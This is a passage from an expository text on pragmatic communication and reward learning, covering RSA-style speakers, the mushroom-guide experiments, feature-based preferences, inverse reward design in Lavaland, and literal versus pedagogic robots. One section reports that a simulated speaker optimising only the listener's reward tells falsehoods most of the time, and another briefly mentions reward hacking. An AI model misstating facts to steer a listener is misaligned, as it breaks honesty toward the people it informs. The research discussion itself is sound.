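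*QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections of a robot's path with spoken ones. It uses a language model to turn the words into a suggested change in the reward weights, rather than modelling the utterance, because the suggested change is easier to put into a Bayesian calculation.

SiPeR, a system introduced in *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does model the speaker. In the paper's example, a shopper says that the jeans on offer are the right size but asks to see something else. SiPeR estimates how likely she would be to say this if she wanted a given item and if she didn't, and compares the two. On one set of conversations, its top recommendation was right 39% of the time with this step and 32% without it. SiPeR first reduces each utterance to a short summary of what the shopper is asking for, so it can't learn much from her exact wording. It also infers which item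 she wants now, not what she generally likes.

To test whether requests reveal lasting preferences, researchers need people with preferences of their own. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave chatbot answers. Longer answers generally got higher ratings, but length mattered less to people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. People's stated general priorities, such as factual accuracy or creativity, did not predict how much they valued length.

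That supports the idea that one request is evidence about later ones. But personal information of any kind improved predictions of users' preferred answers by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what users in general like improved them by 1.11 points. Most people had only about six conversations, too few to estimate their individual weights well.

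## Advice to a mushroom picker: instructions, descriptions and what goes unmentioned

The travel agent had to guess how much a request for one flight revealed about later ones. If a speaker knows that the listener will soon be choosing alone, she can help him by describing what makes an option good instead of telling him which one to pick. Suppose a guide is leading a tourist through a forest where some mushrooms taste much better than others. She can say "Pick the spotted red one", or she can tell him that spots are worth +1. The instruction is enough for today's choice, but the description will still be useful tomorrow in another part of the forest.

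Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) modelled this guide in *How to talk so AI will learn*. A mushroom's value is its colour score (green +2, red 0, blue −2) plus its texture score (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). Only the guide knows the scores. The tourist picks one mushroom from each patch of three.

### From informing to helping

The basic RSA speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs, but this doesn't explain which true thing she should say. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, give the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who cared only about how much the friend learns would have no reason to mention an oncoming car rather than a passing cloud.

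Their speaker instead judges an utterance by what the listener will do after hearing it:

$$U_{\text{present}}(u) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid u)\, R(a)$$

Here $a$ is a mushroom in the patch, $R(a)$ is its true value, and $\pi(a \mid u)$ is the probability that the tourist picks it after hearing $u$. His beliefs matter only through their effect on his choices.

The guide therefore has to predict what the tourist will do. A literal tourist follows an instruction if the named mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. If she instead tells him a feature's score, he accepts it, has no reason to think any other feature good or bad, and usually picks the mushroom that now looks best.

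### One patch or many

The horizon, $H$, is the number of choices the guide expects the tourist to make using her advice. One of them is in the patch in front of them, and the other $H-1$ are in patches she can't see, so she weighs the two like this:

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

$U_{\text{future}}$ is the average reward her advice would bring him in a random patch.

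Suppose an instruction would earn him 3 now and 0.2 in each later patch, while a description would earn him 2 now and 1 in each later patch. Over a trip of $H$ patches, the instruction earns $3 + 0.2(H-1)$ and the description earns $2 + (H-1)$. The description earns him 1 less now but 0.8 more in each later patch, so it is better when the trip has at least three patches ($H > 2.25$).

The mushroom scores produce a similar pattern. Take a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). If the tourist behaves as Sumers and colleagues assume, four pieces of advice would earn him these average rewards per patch:

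| Advice | This patch only | A random later patch | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spots are +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

The instruction is best if the picker visits a single patch, but only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom. If he visits two to four patches, the guide does better to warn him about blue mushrooms. If he visits more, she should tell him about green ones, even though there are none in front of them.

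### Inferring the horizon

A pragmatic tourist can reason backwards from the guide's advice to the scores. If he doesn't know how far ahead she was thinking, he has to infer that too:

$$L_1(w \mid u) \propto \sum_H S_1(u \mid w, H)\, P(H)\, P(w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of scores. He works out how likely she would have been to say what she did under each combination of scores and horizon, then sums over the horizons.

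Suppose she says "Pick the spotted red one." Spots may be valuable in general, or the other two mushrooms may just be worse. Imagine 400 guides, 100 of each kind below, with invented figures for how many would say this:

| Guide | Spots are valuable | The others are just worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of this patch only | 80 | 80 |
| Thinking of later patches too | 30 | 10 |

Of the 200 guides who say it, 160 are thinking only of this patch, so the tourist should be 80% sure that his guide is too. He should be 55% sure that spots are valuable (110 out of 200). He would have stayed at 50% if he had assumed she was thinking only of this patch, and gone up to 75% if he had assumed she was teaching him for later. Unlike the travel agent, who treated every request alike, the tourist gets evidence about the guide's horizon from the kind of sentence she chose.

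### What the guides said

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide, and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, who would then visit zero, one or three more patches. The guides chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never found out what the tourists picked.

They produced 2,772 utterances. As the model predicts, they preferred instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when he was visiting more. The researchers then gave the utterances to several simulated listeners. The middle column shows the average reward each listener would earn in a random patch, where perfect choices would earn 1.75. The last column shows how much reward each missed over 25 choices when it also learned from experience.

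| Listener | Reward in a random patch | Reward missed over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | n/a | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the horizon worked about as well as knowing it. The listener who inferred it earned 0.01 more in a random patch, which was a small but statistically significant difference, while the listener who knew it missed less reward when learning from experience. A listener who always assumed a horizon of four did nearly as well, so most of the improvement over the literal listener didn't depend on inferring the horizon.

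All of the gain came from instructions. Compared with a literal reading, reasoning about the guide raised the average reward from an instruction by 0.42 but, more surprisingly, lowered the average reward from a description by 0.07. The literal listener is easy to beat on instructions because it learns nothing from them about other mushrooms. If a guide told it to take solid green ones, it kept doing so even after experience suggested that spotted green ones were better.

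### Why the guides didn't exaggerate

A guide who cares only about the tourist's rewards should often lie. In the patch above, "Spots are +1" leads a literal tourist to pick the spotted red mushroom 91% of the time. The false sentence "Spots are +2" raises this to over 99%. For a trip of two patches, it would earn him 0.81 per patch, more than any of the true sentences in the table. In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, such a speaker told the truth only 36% of the time when she considered three options, and 53% when she considered all nine.

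Participants' descriptions were almost always true, which explains why reasoning about the speaker made descriptions less useful. The pragmatic listener assumed a guide who was willing to misstate values, so it treated +2 as quite possible after "Spots are +1". It would have done better by taking the description as true.

The model leaves out Grice's maxim of Quality and a practical reason for following it. A tourist who believes that spots are +2 and later learns that green is +2 can't tell that a solid green mushroom, worth 2, is better than a spotted red one, which is really worth 1. The model's guide speaks once and doesn't consider what else the tourist may learn. The experiment may also have encouraged honesty a little, since only a feature's true score counted as correct in its eight attention checks.

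*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that tested the conflict directly. People cared about both truth and usefulness, and traded one against the other by degrees when they couldn't have both. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) models this trade-off with a weighted sum, like the one for politeness. When people had to choose between a false statement and silence, they were more willing to make the statement the more helpful it was. Their honesty in the 2022 experiment may therefore have depended partly on having a true alternative. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, did not make false statements, however helpful, unless the researchers told it to focus on being helpful.

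### Asking people why

The guide volunteers her advice, but researchers often learn what people want by showing them two options and asking which is better. Developers of language models use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose the better option more reliably when the gap is larger:

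$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_2) = \frac{\exp R(a_1)}{\exp R(a_1) + \exp R(a_2)}$$

A mushroom worth 2 would be chosen over one worth 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A comparison, like the traveller's choice of flight, doesn't show which feature mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. A reward model can fit every choice by rewarding red, but the robot will then pick the wrong box when the small one is red.

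In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people say which mushroom they prefer, which one is better on each feature, and which features mattered to their choice. The method treats any feature they don't mention as irrelevant and uses that assumption to create extra training data.

Suppose the first number for each mushroom is its poison content and the second is its size. The user prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and mentions only the poison. If size is irrelevant, swapping the sizes shouldn't change her preference, so the method adds a second comparison in which she prefers ⟨0, 2⟩ to ⟨10, 1⟩.

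A preference for small mushrooms could explain the first comparison but not the second, where she takes the larger one. A linear reward function can explain both only if poison counts against a mushroom, and the best fit gives size no weight. An answer that mentions only one of six features can produce up to 31 extra comparisons.

Peng and colleagues first tried this with simulated users who cared about one, three or all of six features. The full method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than comparisons alone, and its advantage was largest when few features mattered. Feature questions and extra comparisons each helped separately. The method also did better than comparisons alone on 20 reward functions from the flight-booking game, where GPT-4 inferred from customers' descriptions which features mattered to them.

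In a user study, 36 people answered 30 questions each, with 12 people assigned to each of three formats. The full method again learned best, especially when few features mattered. People who answered feature questions without giving reasons took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and found the task harder. People who compared mushrooms, answered feature questions and gave reasons did not differ significantly from those who only compared. It would be odd if more questions took less effort, so with 12 people per group these results are weak evidence of how much effort the questions take.

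The study also provides little evidence about what speakers leave unmentioned. The simulated users named exactly the features that mattered, and the human participants worked from a reward function the researchers had given them. Those participants could look up which features were irrelevant, whereas people describing their own tastes have to notice what matters to them and decide what is worth saying.

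### Four features nobody mentioned

How much a listener can learn from silence depends on how likely she was to speak. Suppose people never cite a feature that doesn't matter to them. With some invented figures for a choice between two mushrooms:

| Unmentioned feature | Chance that it matters, beforehand | How often people mention it if it matters | Chance that it matters, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
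| Colour, which is easy to name | 50% | 90% | 9% |
| Smell, which is hard to describe | 50% | 30% | 41% |
| Poison, which is too obvious to mention | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| Weight, which is equal for both | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The rule that unmentioned features are irrelevant is reasonable for colour but wrong for the other features. Peng and colleagues limit the errors this causes by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so if both mushrooms weigh the same, swapping their weights changes nothing. A stronger version, which they describe but don't use, would treat weight as irrelevant in general and create pairs with any weights.

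The cautious version can still go badly wrong when the options differ in a feature too obvious to mention. Suppose one mushroom is tasty and safe, and the other is bland and poisonous. The user picks the first "because it's tastier", taking it for granted that nobody wants to be poisoned. The method then swaps which mushroom is poisonous and infers that she would rather eat a tasty poisonous mushroom than a bland safe one.

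A feature may also go unmentioned because it made little difference this time. Someone who chooses a nonstop flight may not mention that it costs $20 more. She would probably still choose it if it cost $20 less, so the extra comparison is true. But training on it pushes the weight on price towards zero. For features whose importance depends on the situation, *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) instead has people compare two situations on one feature at a time, and lets them answer that there is no difference.

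When the mushroom guide says "Green is +2", the listener modeled by Sumers and colleagues infers that no texture is likely to be worth as much as +2 or as little as −2. He doesn't infer that textures are worth nothing, because she could send only one message and would have chosen an important one. He would have better evidence that texture is irrelevant if she could have listed every feature that mattered and had left it out.

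Hwang and colleagues offer two ways to interpret a stated reason. The stricter one requires that everything else favour neither option, while the looser one requires only that the reason explain more of the preference than everything else does. They recommend the looser one when many different reasons could explain people's choices, and it is probably safer to assume that this is true of people in general.

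The user may also have forgotten a feature. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) notes that speakers who plan around a listener's changing beliefs have been tested only on simulated listeners, who "never wonder whether the speaker has simply overlooked something". A listener who does wonder can ask, as a robot does in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). It names the feature it is unsure about and requests a demonstration, so it doesn't have to guess what the silence meant.

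### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all these kinds of feedback as choices among alternatives. A modeller has to specify the set of things the person could have done, $C$, and a "grounding" function, $\psi$, that says what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. The person then tends to choose the option with the best result:

$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\alpha\, R(\psi(c))\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\alpha\, R(\psi(c'))\right)}$$

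If $C$ contains two mushrooms and α = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The same formula covers feedback that doesn't look like an answer to anything:

| What the person does | What she could have done instead | What her choice means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two options | Preferred the other | Do what she preferred |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different instruction | Do something consistent with her words |
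| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stay where it is |

A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving. But a speaker who wanted that would have said so, and the formula takes this into account. Jeon and colleagues call their treatment of language equivalent to RSA. It scores words by the behaviour they lead to rather than by how well they inform the listener, so it is closer to the mushroom guide than to the speaker who says "blue".

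The guide fits this scheme. Her alternatives are the 25 sentences on the menus, and the grounding is what a literal tourist would do after hearing each one, now and in later patches. When she chooses an instruction, she also decides against a description. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice" and suggest that robots should learn from it too, much as the tourist learns about the horizon from the guide's choice.

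Peng and colleagues' method only partly fits. Their comparisons are choices of this kind. The list of reasons could be one too, since a user with six features to consider could give any of 64 lists, including an empty one. But the method doesn't calculate how likely the user was to give each list. If it did, it could support a weak conclusion about smell and a strong one about colour.

That calculation would require knowing which lists she could have given, and a wrong assumption about them can lead to serious mistakes. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

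Freedman and colleagues prove that such mistakes cancel out on average if the person would have made the same choice from either set and the robot is equally likely to confuse the sets in either direction. The worst errors arose when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to her. It could then take her choice as evidence for the opposite of what she wanted. A listener makes the same kind of mistake if he assumes that a user could have described a smell she has no words for.

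## How much a robot should infer: a forgotten penalty for lava and a path around grass

Someone who writes a reward function for a robot is in much the same position as the mushroom guide. She describes what makes an outcome good, and the robot acts on her description in places she can't see. It has to decide how to interpret anything she left out.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer named Alice wants a robot to drive quickly to a target and keep off the grass where it can. Her reward function works well when she tests the robot among lawns and dirt paths, but she never thinks about lava, so the function gives it no penalty. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

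Thinking about why Alice wrote what she did should make this robot less sure of what she wants, but similar reasoning can make a robot more sure. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches a person take a paved path around a lawn. If the robot thinks the person is trying to teach it something, it will conclude that the grass is forbidden, though the person may just have happened to take the path.

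### What the missing penalty means

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, rather than as a definition of it. They compare her to the speaker in Gricean models, and their example of an implicature is "some of the apples are red". Their designer tends to write a function that makes the robot behave well, by her true standards, in the world where she tests it:

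$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights she wrote, $w^*$ is the list she really wants, and $\tilde M$ is the test world. The robot's route there, when it follows $\tilde w$, is $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts what it meets on the way, such as steps and squares of grass. Multiplying these counts by the true weights shows how good the route really is. The robot then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

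$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\, P(w^*)$$

The test world has no lava, so every route through it has a lava count of zero. The true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero, so what Alice wrote can't be evidence about that weight.

Suppose each step costs 1 point, and in the test world the robot can reach the target in two steps across a square of grass or in four steps around it. Grass really costs either 3 points or nothing, lava is really worth −10, 0 or +10, and all six combinations are equally likely beforehand. Alice penalises grass, which sends the robot around it. If grass costs 3, going around scores −4 and crossing scores −5, so with α = 1 she would do this 73% of the time. If grass costs nothing, crossing scores −2, and she would do it only 12% of the time. These are the robot's beliefs once it has seen her penalty:

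| What Alice wants | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Grass costs nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The robot is now 86% sure that she cares about grass, but it has learned nothing about lava from her silence, just as a listener learns nothing from a mushroom picker's silence about weight when both mushrooms weigh the same.

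The calculation is harder with realistic rewards, because the robot has to compare Alice's function with every other function she could have written, and plan a route for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One is to compare Alice's function with only a random sample of alternatives. The other is to work out how the robot would have behaved in the test world using her function, and treat that behaviour as an expert's demonstration. The more the robot trusts Alice as a designer, the more of these demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

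### Why uncertainty isn't enough

Now put the robot somewhere with lava. It can reach the target in four steps, one of them onto lava, or in eight steps along a dirt path:

| Route | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average reward over the reward functions it still considers possible drives through the lava. When rewards are sums of weighted features, this is the same as using the average weights, and the average weight on lava here is 0, as in the function Alice wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among those reward functions, so it drives around the lava.

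The result of planning for the worst case depends on the reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. Suppose the robot scores each route by how much better it is than driving through the lava. The lava route then scores 0 whatever lava is worth, while the detour could score 6, −4 or −14, so the lava route has the better worst case. The researchers tried three reference points, and the average of what the robot had encountered in training worked best.

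### Lavaland

The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a lava detector that had never gone off. In another, it had two terrain sensors that had always agreed in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A reward function based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both. In both versions, the cautious robot drove onto lava much less often than a robot that took the reward function literally.

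The harder versions had no lava detector. The robot received 50 measurements of each square. Its designer had taught it what grass, dirt and targets look like but had forgotten that lava exists. The cautious robot still avoided lava well when the reward depended directly on the measurements. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier was quite likely to label some lava as a target.

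These results show that the method works when a designer makes the kind of mistake it assumes. The designers were simulated, though, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may make more systematic errors. They also point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things too, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

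The method also can't make a robot uncertain about something it can't represent. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes related simulations in which a robot learned from a person's orders. Irrelevant features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them out, but a robot that lacked relevant features could end up "confidently wrong".

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar idea by training a system against a set of reward functions that could plausibly stand in for the true one, instead of relying on the one the designer supplied.

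### The person who takes the path

In Milli and Dragan's example, the robot knows that pavement is always allowed and considers grass equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. A person could reach her goal equally quickly by crossing the grass or taking the paved path.

Suppose 100 people are at lawns where the grass is forbidden and another 100 are at lawns where it is allowed. The first 100 all take the path. If the others are just trying to get somewhere, 50 of them take the path too. Of the 150 people on the path, 100 are beside forbidden grass, so a robot that sees someone take the path should be two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden.

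If people are trying to teach the robot, everyone who is allowed to cross the grass will cross it, because only crossing shows that it is allowed. The robot can then be certain that the grass is forbidden wherever someone takes the path. Taking the path is like saying "blue", which fits two objects, while crossing the grass is like saying "circle", which fits only one.

The first robot is literal because it assumes the person is simply pursuing her goal. The second assumes that she is choosing her actions to inform it. Milli and Dragan call this second robot pedagogic, and others call it pragmatic, like the pragmatic listener in RSA.

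### Why anyone would teach a robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to expect such lessons. It describes a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Her teaching and the robot's learning both increase the shared reward, so neither needs a separate incentive.

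In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she ignored the robot. The robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 at first, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

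Making one of each earns 51 in total, and making two staples earns 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas the expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

This calculation gives the best pair of strategies if the person and the robot can agree on them beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the two can't.

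### Which misunderstanding is worse?

The robot can therefore misjudge the person by reading a lesson into something she did by chance, or by missing a lesson she meant to give. Both errors are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between the speaker a listener assumes and the actual speaker.

To compare them, suppose the robot at the lawn can act on its best guess, which scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or ask, which always gets the right answer but scores only 0.8. When it sees someone on the path, the literal robot is only two-thirds sure, so it asks. The pragmatic robot never asks. Their average scores are:

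| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who is just walking | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Person who is teaching | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff $U$:

$$U(\text{teaching, pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teaching, literal}) \ge U(\text{walking, literal}) \ge U(\text{walking, pragmatic})$$

The proof has three steps:

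1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a person who is teaching, so a literal robot can't do better with her.
2. A person who teaches is adapting her behaviour to a literal robot, so she does at least as well with one as a person who ignores it.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a person who is just walking, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with her.

The second step requires only that teaching doesn't make things worse, so the result holds even if people teach badly.

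Milli and Dragan take this as a reason to think the literal robot is the safer choice. But the two mismatched pairs, in the middle and at the end of the ranking, differ in the person as well as the robot, and a designer can choose only the robot. The pragmatic robot is at least as good as the literal one with a teacher, and the literal robot is at least as good with anyone else. In the table, the pragmatic robot scores 0.10 more than the literal one with a teacher and 0.10 less with anyone else, so it is the better choice if more than half of people teach. If a wrong guess scored −1 instead of 0, more than 78% would have to teach. The theorem doesn't establish how many people teach or how bad a wrong guess is.

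### Sixty people and eight rewards

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a study first published in 2016. Sixty people moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each color of square (orange, purple or cyan) could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to earn points. The others knew that someone would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that any points the observer earned would also be added to their own.

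People showing the task took detours over several safe colours and often went back over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard learning algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator is an expert doing the task, learned the rewards better from people who were showing it. So a literal learner benefits from teaching, as the second step of the proof assumes.

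Milli and Dragan then had each robot guess which of the eight reward functions a demonstrator had. As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot watching people who were just doing the task did significantly worse than a literal robot watching people teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when both watched people teach.

That last difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that literal robots are better with real teachers. But the pragmatic robot's clear advantage with simulated teachers disappeared with real ones.

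Part of the reason may be that some of the people asked to teach didn't teach the way the robot expected. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot should have outperformed the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

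### A better prediction and a worse guess

The teaching model was better than the literal one at predicting what the teachers did, which makes the pragmatic robot's result look odd. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse at inferring the goal behind it. Their proof uses nine observations, which could be the routes of nine walkers:

| | Cross the grass | Take the path | Take the road |
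|---|---|---|---|
| Grass allowed (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass forbidden (6 people) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these proportions exactly. Model B matches them when the grass is allowed, but when the grass is forbidden, it wrongly predicts that two-thirds of people will take the path and one-third will take the road. The nine routes are four times as probable under A as under B.

We can use each model to infer the rule from the route, treating both rules as equally likely beforehand. Crossing the grass or taking the road reveals the rule under either model, so the models differ only on the three people who took the path. Model A gives each rule a probability of 1/2, so its probability of being right about all three people is 1/8, or 0.125. Model B gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3, and that is the true rule for two of the three, so its probability of being right about all of them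 is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.148.

Model B does better here because the prior is wrong. Forbidden lawns are twice as common as permitted ones, and B's mistake about the path happens to compensate for that error. With the right prior, A would also give "forbidden" a probability of 2/3. A wrong prior probably doesn't explain the results with coloured squares, because people demonstrated all eight reward functions and the robot treated them as equally likely.

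A more general explanation is that a model fits the data better when it correctly predicts anything people do, including things they would do whatever their goal, such as teachers wandering back and forth. But the robot learns about the goal only from behaviour that is more likely under one reward function than another.

### The case for expecting to be taught

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, argue that robots should expect people to teach them. In one of their simulations, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. When she waits instead of chopping spinach, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach to show it. A literal robot that sees the same actions doesn't work this out.

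With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

| How reliably the person picks the best action (α) | Literal robot, person not teaching | Pragmatic robot, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

In both columns, the simulated person behaves as the robot expects. Milli and Dragan's ranking already puts the second kind of pair above the first, and these results show how large the gap can be. Other simulations of well-matched pairs gave similar results. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), a pragmatic learner with a good teacher learned to identify every goal about twice as fast as a literal learner with an ordinary demonstrator. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement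 Learning* (2018) that teaching also emerged in larger problems.

None of this shows what happens when a person and a robot are badly matched. Fisac and colleagues note that a person could press a blue button to ask for either a blue object or a red one, as long as both sides share the code. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a case where such codes can achieve the best possible performance, but performance can be arbitrarily bad if the person and the robot use different codes.

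A newer argument is that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot each add one block to a half-built structure. The first possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person goes first and puts hers at the side, which is the only right move for the first shape and one of two for the second. If the robot's prior for the first shape is $b$, a literal robot now gives it

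$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With equal priors, this probability is 2/3, as it was for the grass. But if the prior for the first shape is 0.2, the probability is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also completes the second shape. Whenever the prior for the first shape is below 1/3, she can't get that shape whatever she does. A pragmatic robot takes a block at the side as a sure sign of the first shape, so she can get either shape.

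Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes the pragmatic robot easier to control whether or not its model of people is accurate. It does, but people who don't know the code pay for it. If 20% of people want the first shape, the pairs build the right one this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who is just building | 80% | 60% |
| Person who is teaching | 80% | 100% |

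Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can put her block on top next time, but someone who wants the first shape from the literal robot has no better move to learn. This is a good argument for the pragmatic robot if people use it often and mistakes do little harm, but a much weaker one if the first mistake is serious or nobody notices it.

### Can the robot tell who is teaching?

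The robot could also infer what kind of person it is watching, as the tourist inferred his guide's horizon. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) presents that inference as a form of inverse reward design. At the lawn, a robot that thinks half of people teach would expect 125 out of 200 people to take the path, 100 of them beside forbidden grass. So when it saw someone on the path, it would be 80% sure that the grass was forbidden, between the literal robot's 67% and the pragmatic robot's 100%.

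Narrowing it down further is difficult because a person who takes the path at half the lawns she passes may be teaching in a town where half are forbidden, or choosing at random in a town where none are. The robot would learn more by watching people at a lawn whose rule it already knows, because someone who takes the path beside permitted grass isn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan tried a version of this reply. They gave the robot a model in which people mix teaching with ordinary behaviour. This model predicted the demonstrations far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses didn't improve. Their result shows that letting the robot be unsure who is teaching isn't enough, though a better model of how people differ might still help.

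Mayn found that people adjust to how competent they think a speaker is. But simulations in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) suggest that having speakers be clearer may help more than having listeners infer more. When speakers kept their descriptions of objects short, a literal listener picked the right object 80.5% of the time and a pragmatic listener 81.2%. When speakers said more, both listeners were right about 85.5% of the time. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach.

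### Becoming less sure and becoming more sure

Reasoning about the person moves the two robots in opposite directions:

| | Taken literally | After reasoning about the person | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's reward function | Lava is worth 0 | Lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 | Needless detours and questions |
| A person on the path | Grass is forbidden with probability 2/3 | Grass is certainly forbidden | A confident wrong guess |

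The first kind of mistake is usually less serious, because a robot that is too unsure can wait or ask. But waiting isn't always safe. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a self-driving car, which may do better to act on its best guess than to wait for a passenger to work out what is happening and take over.

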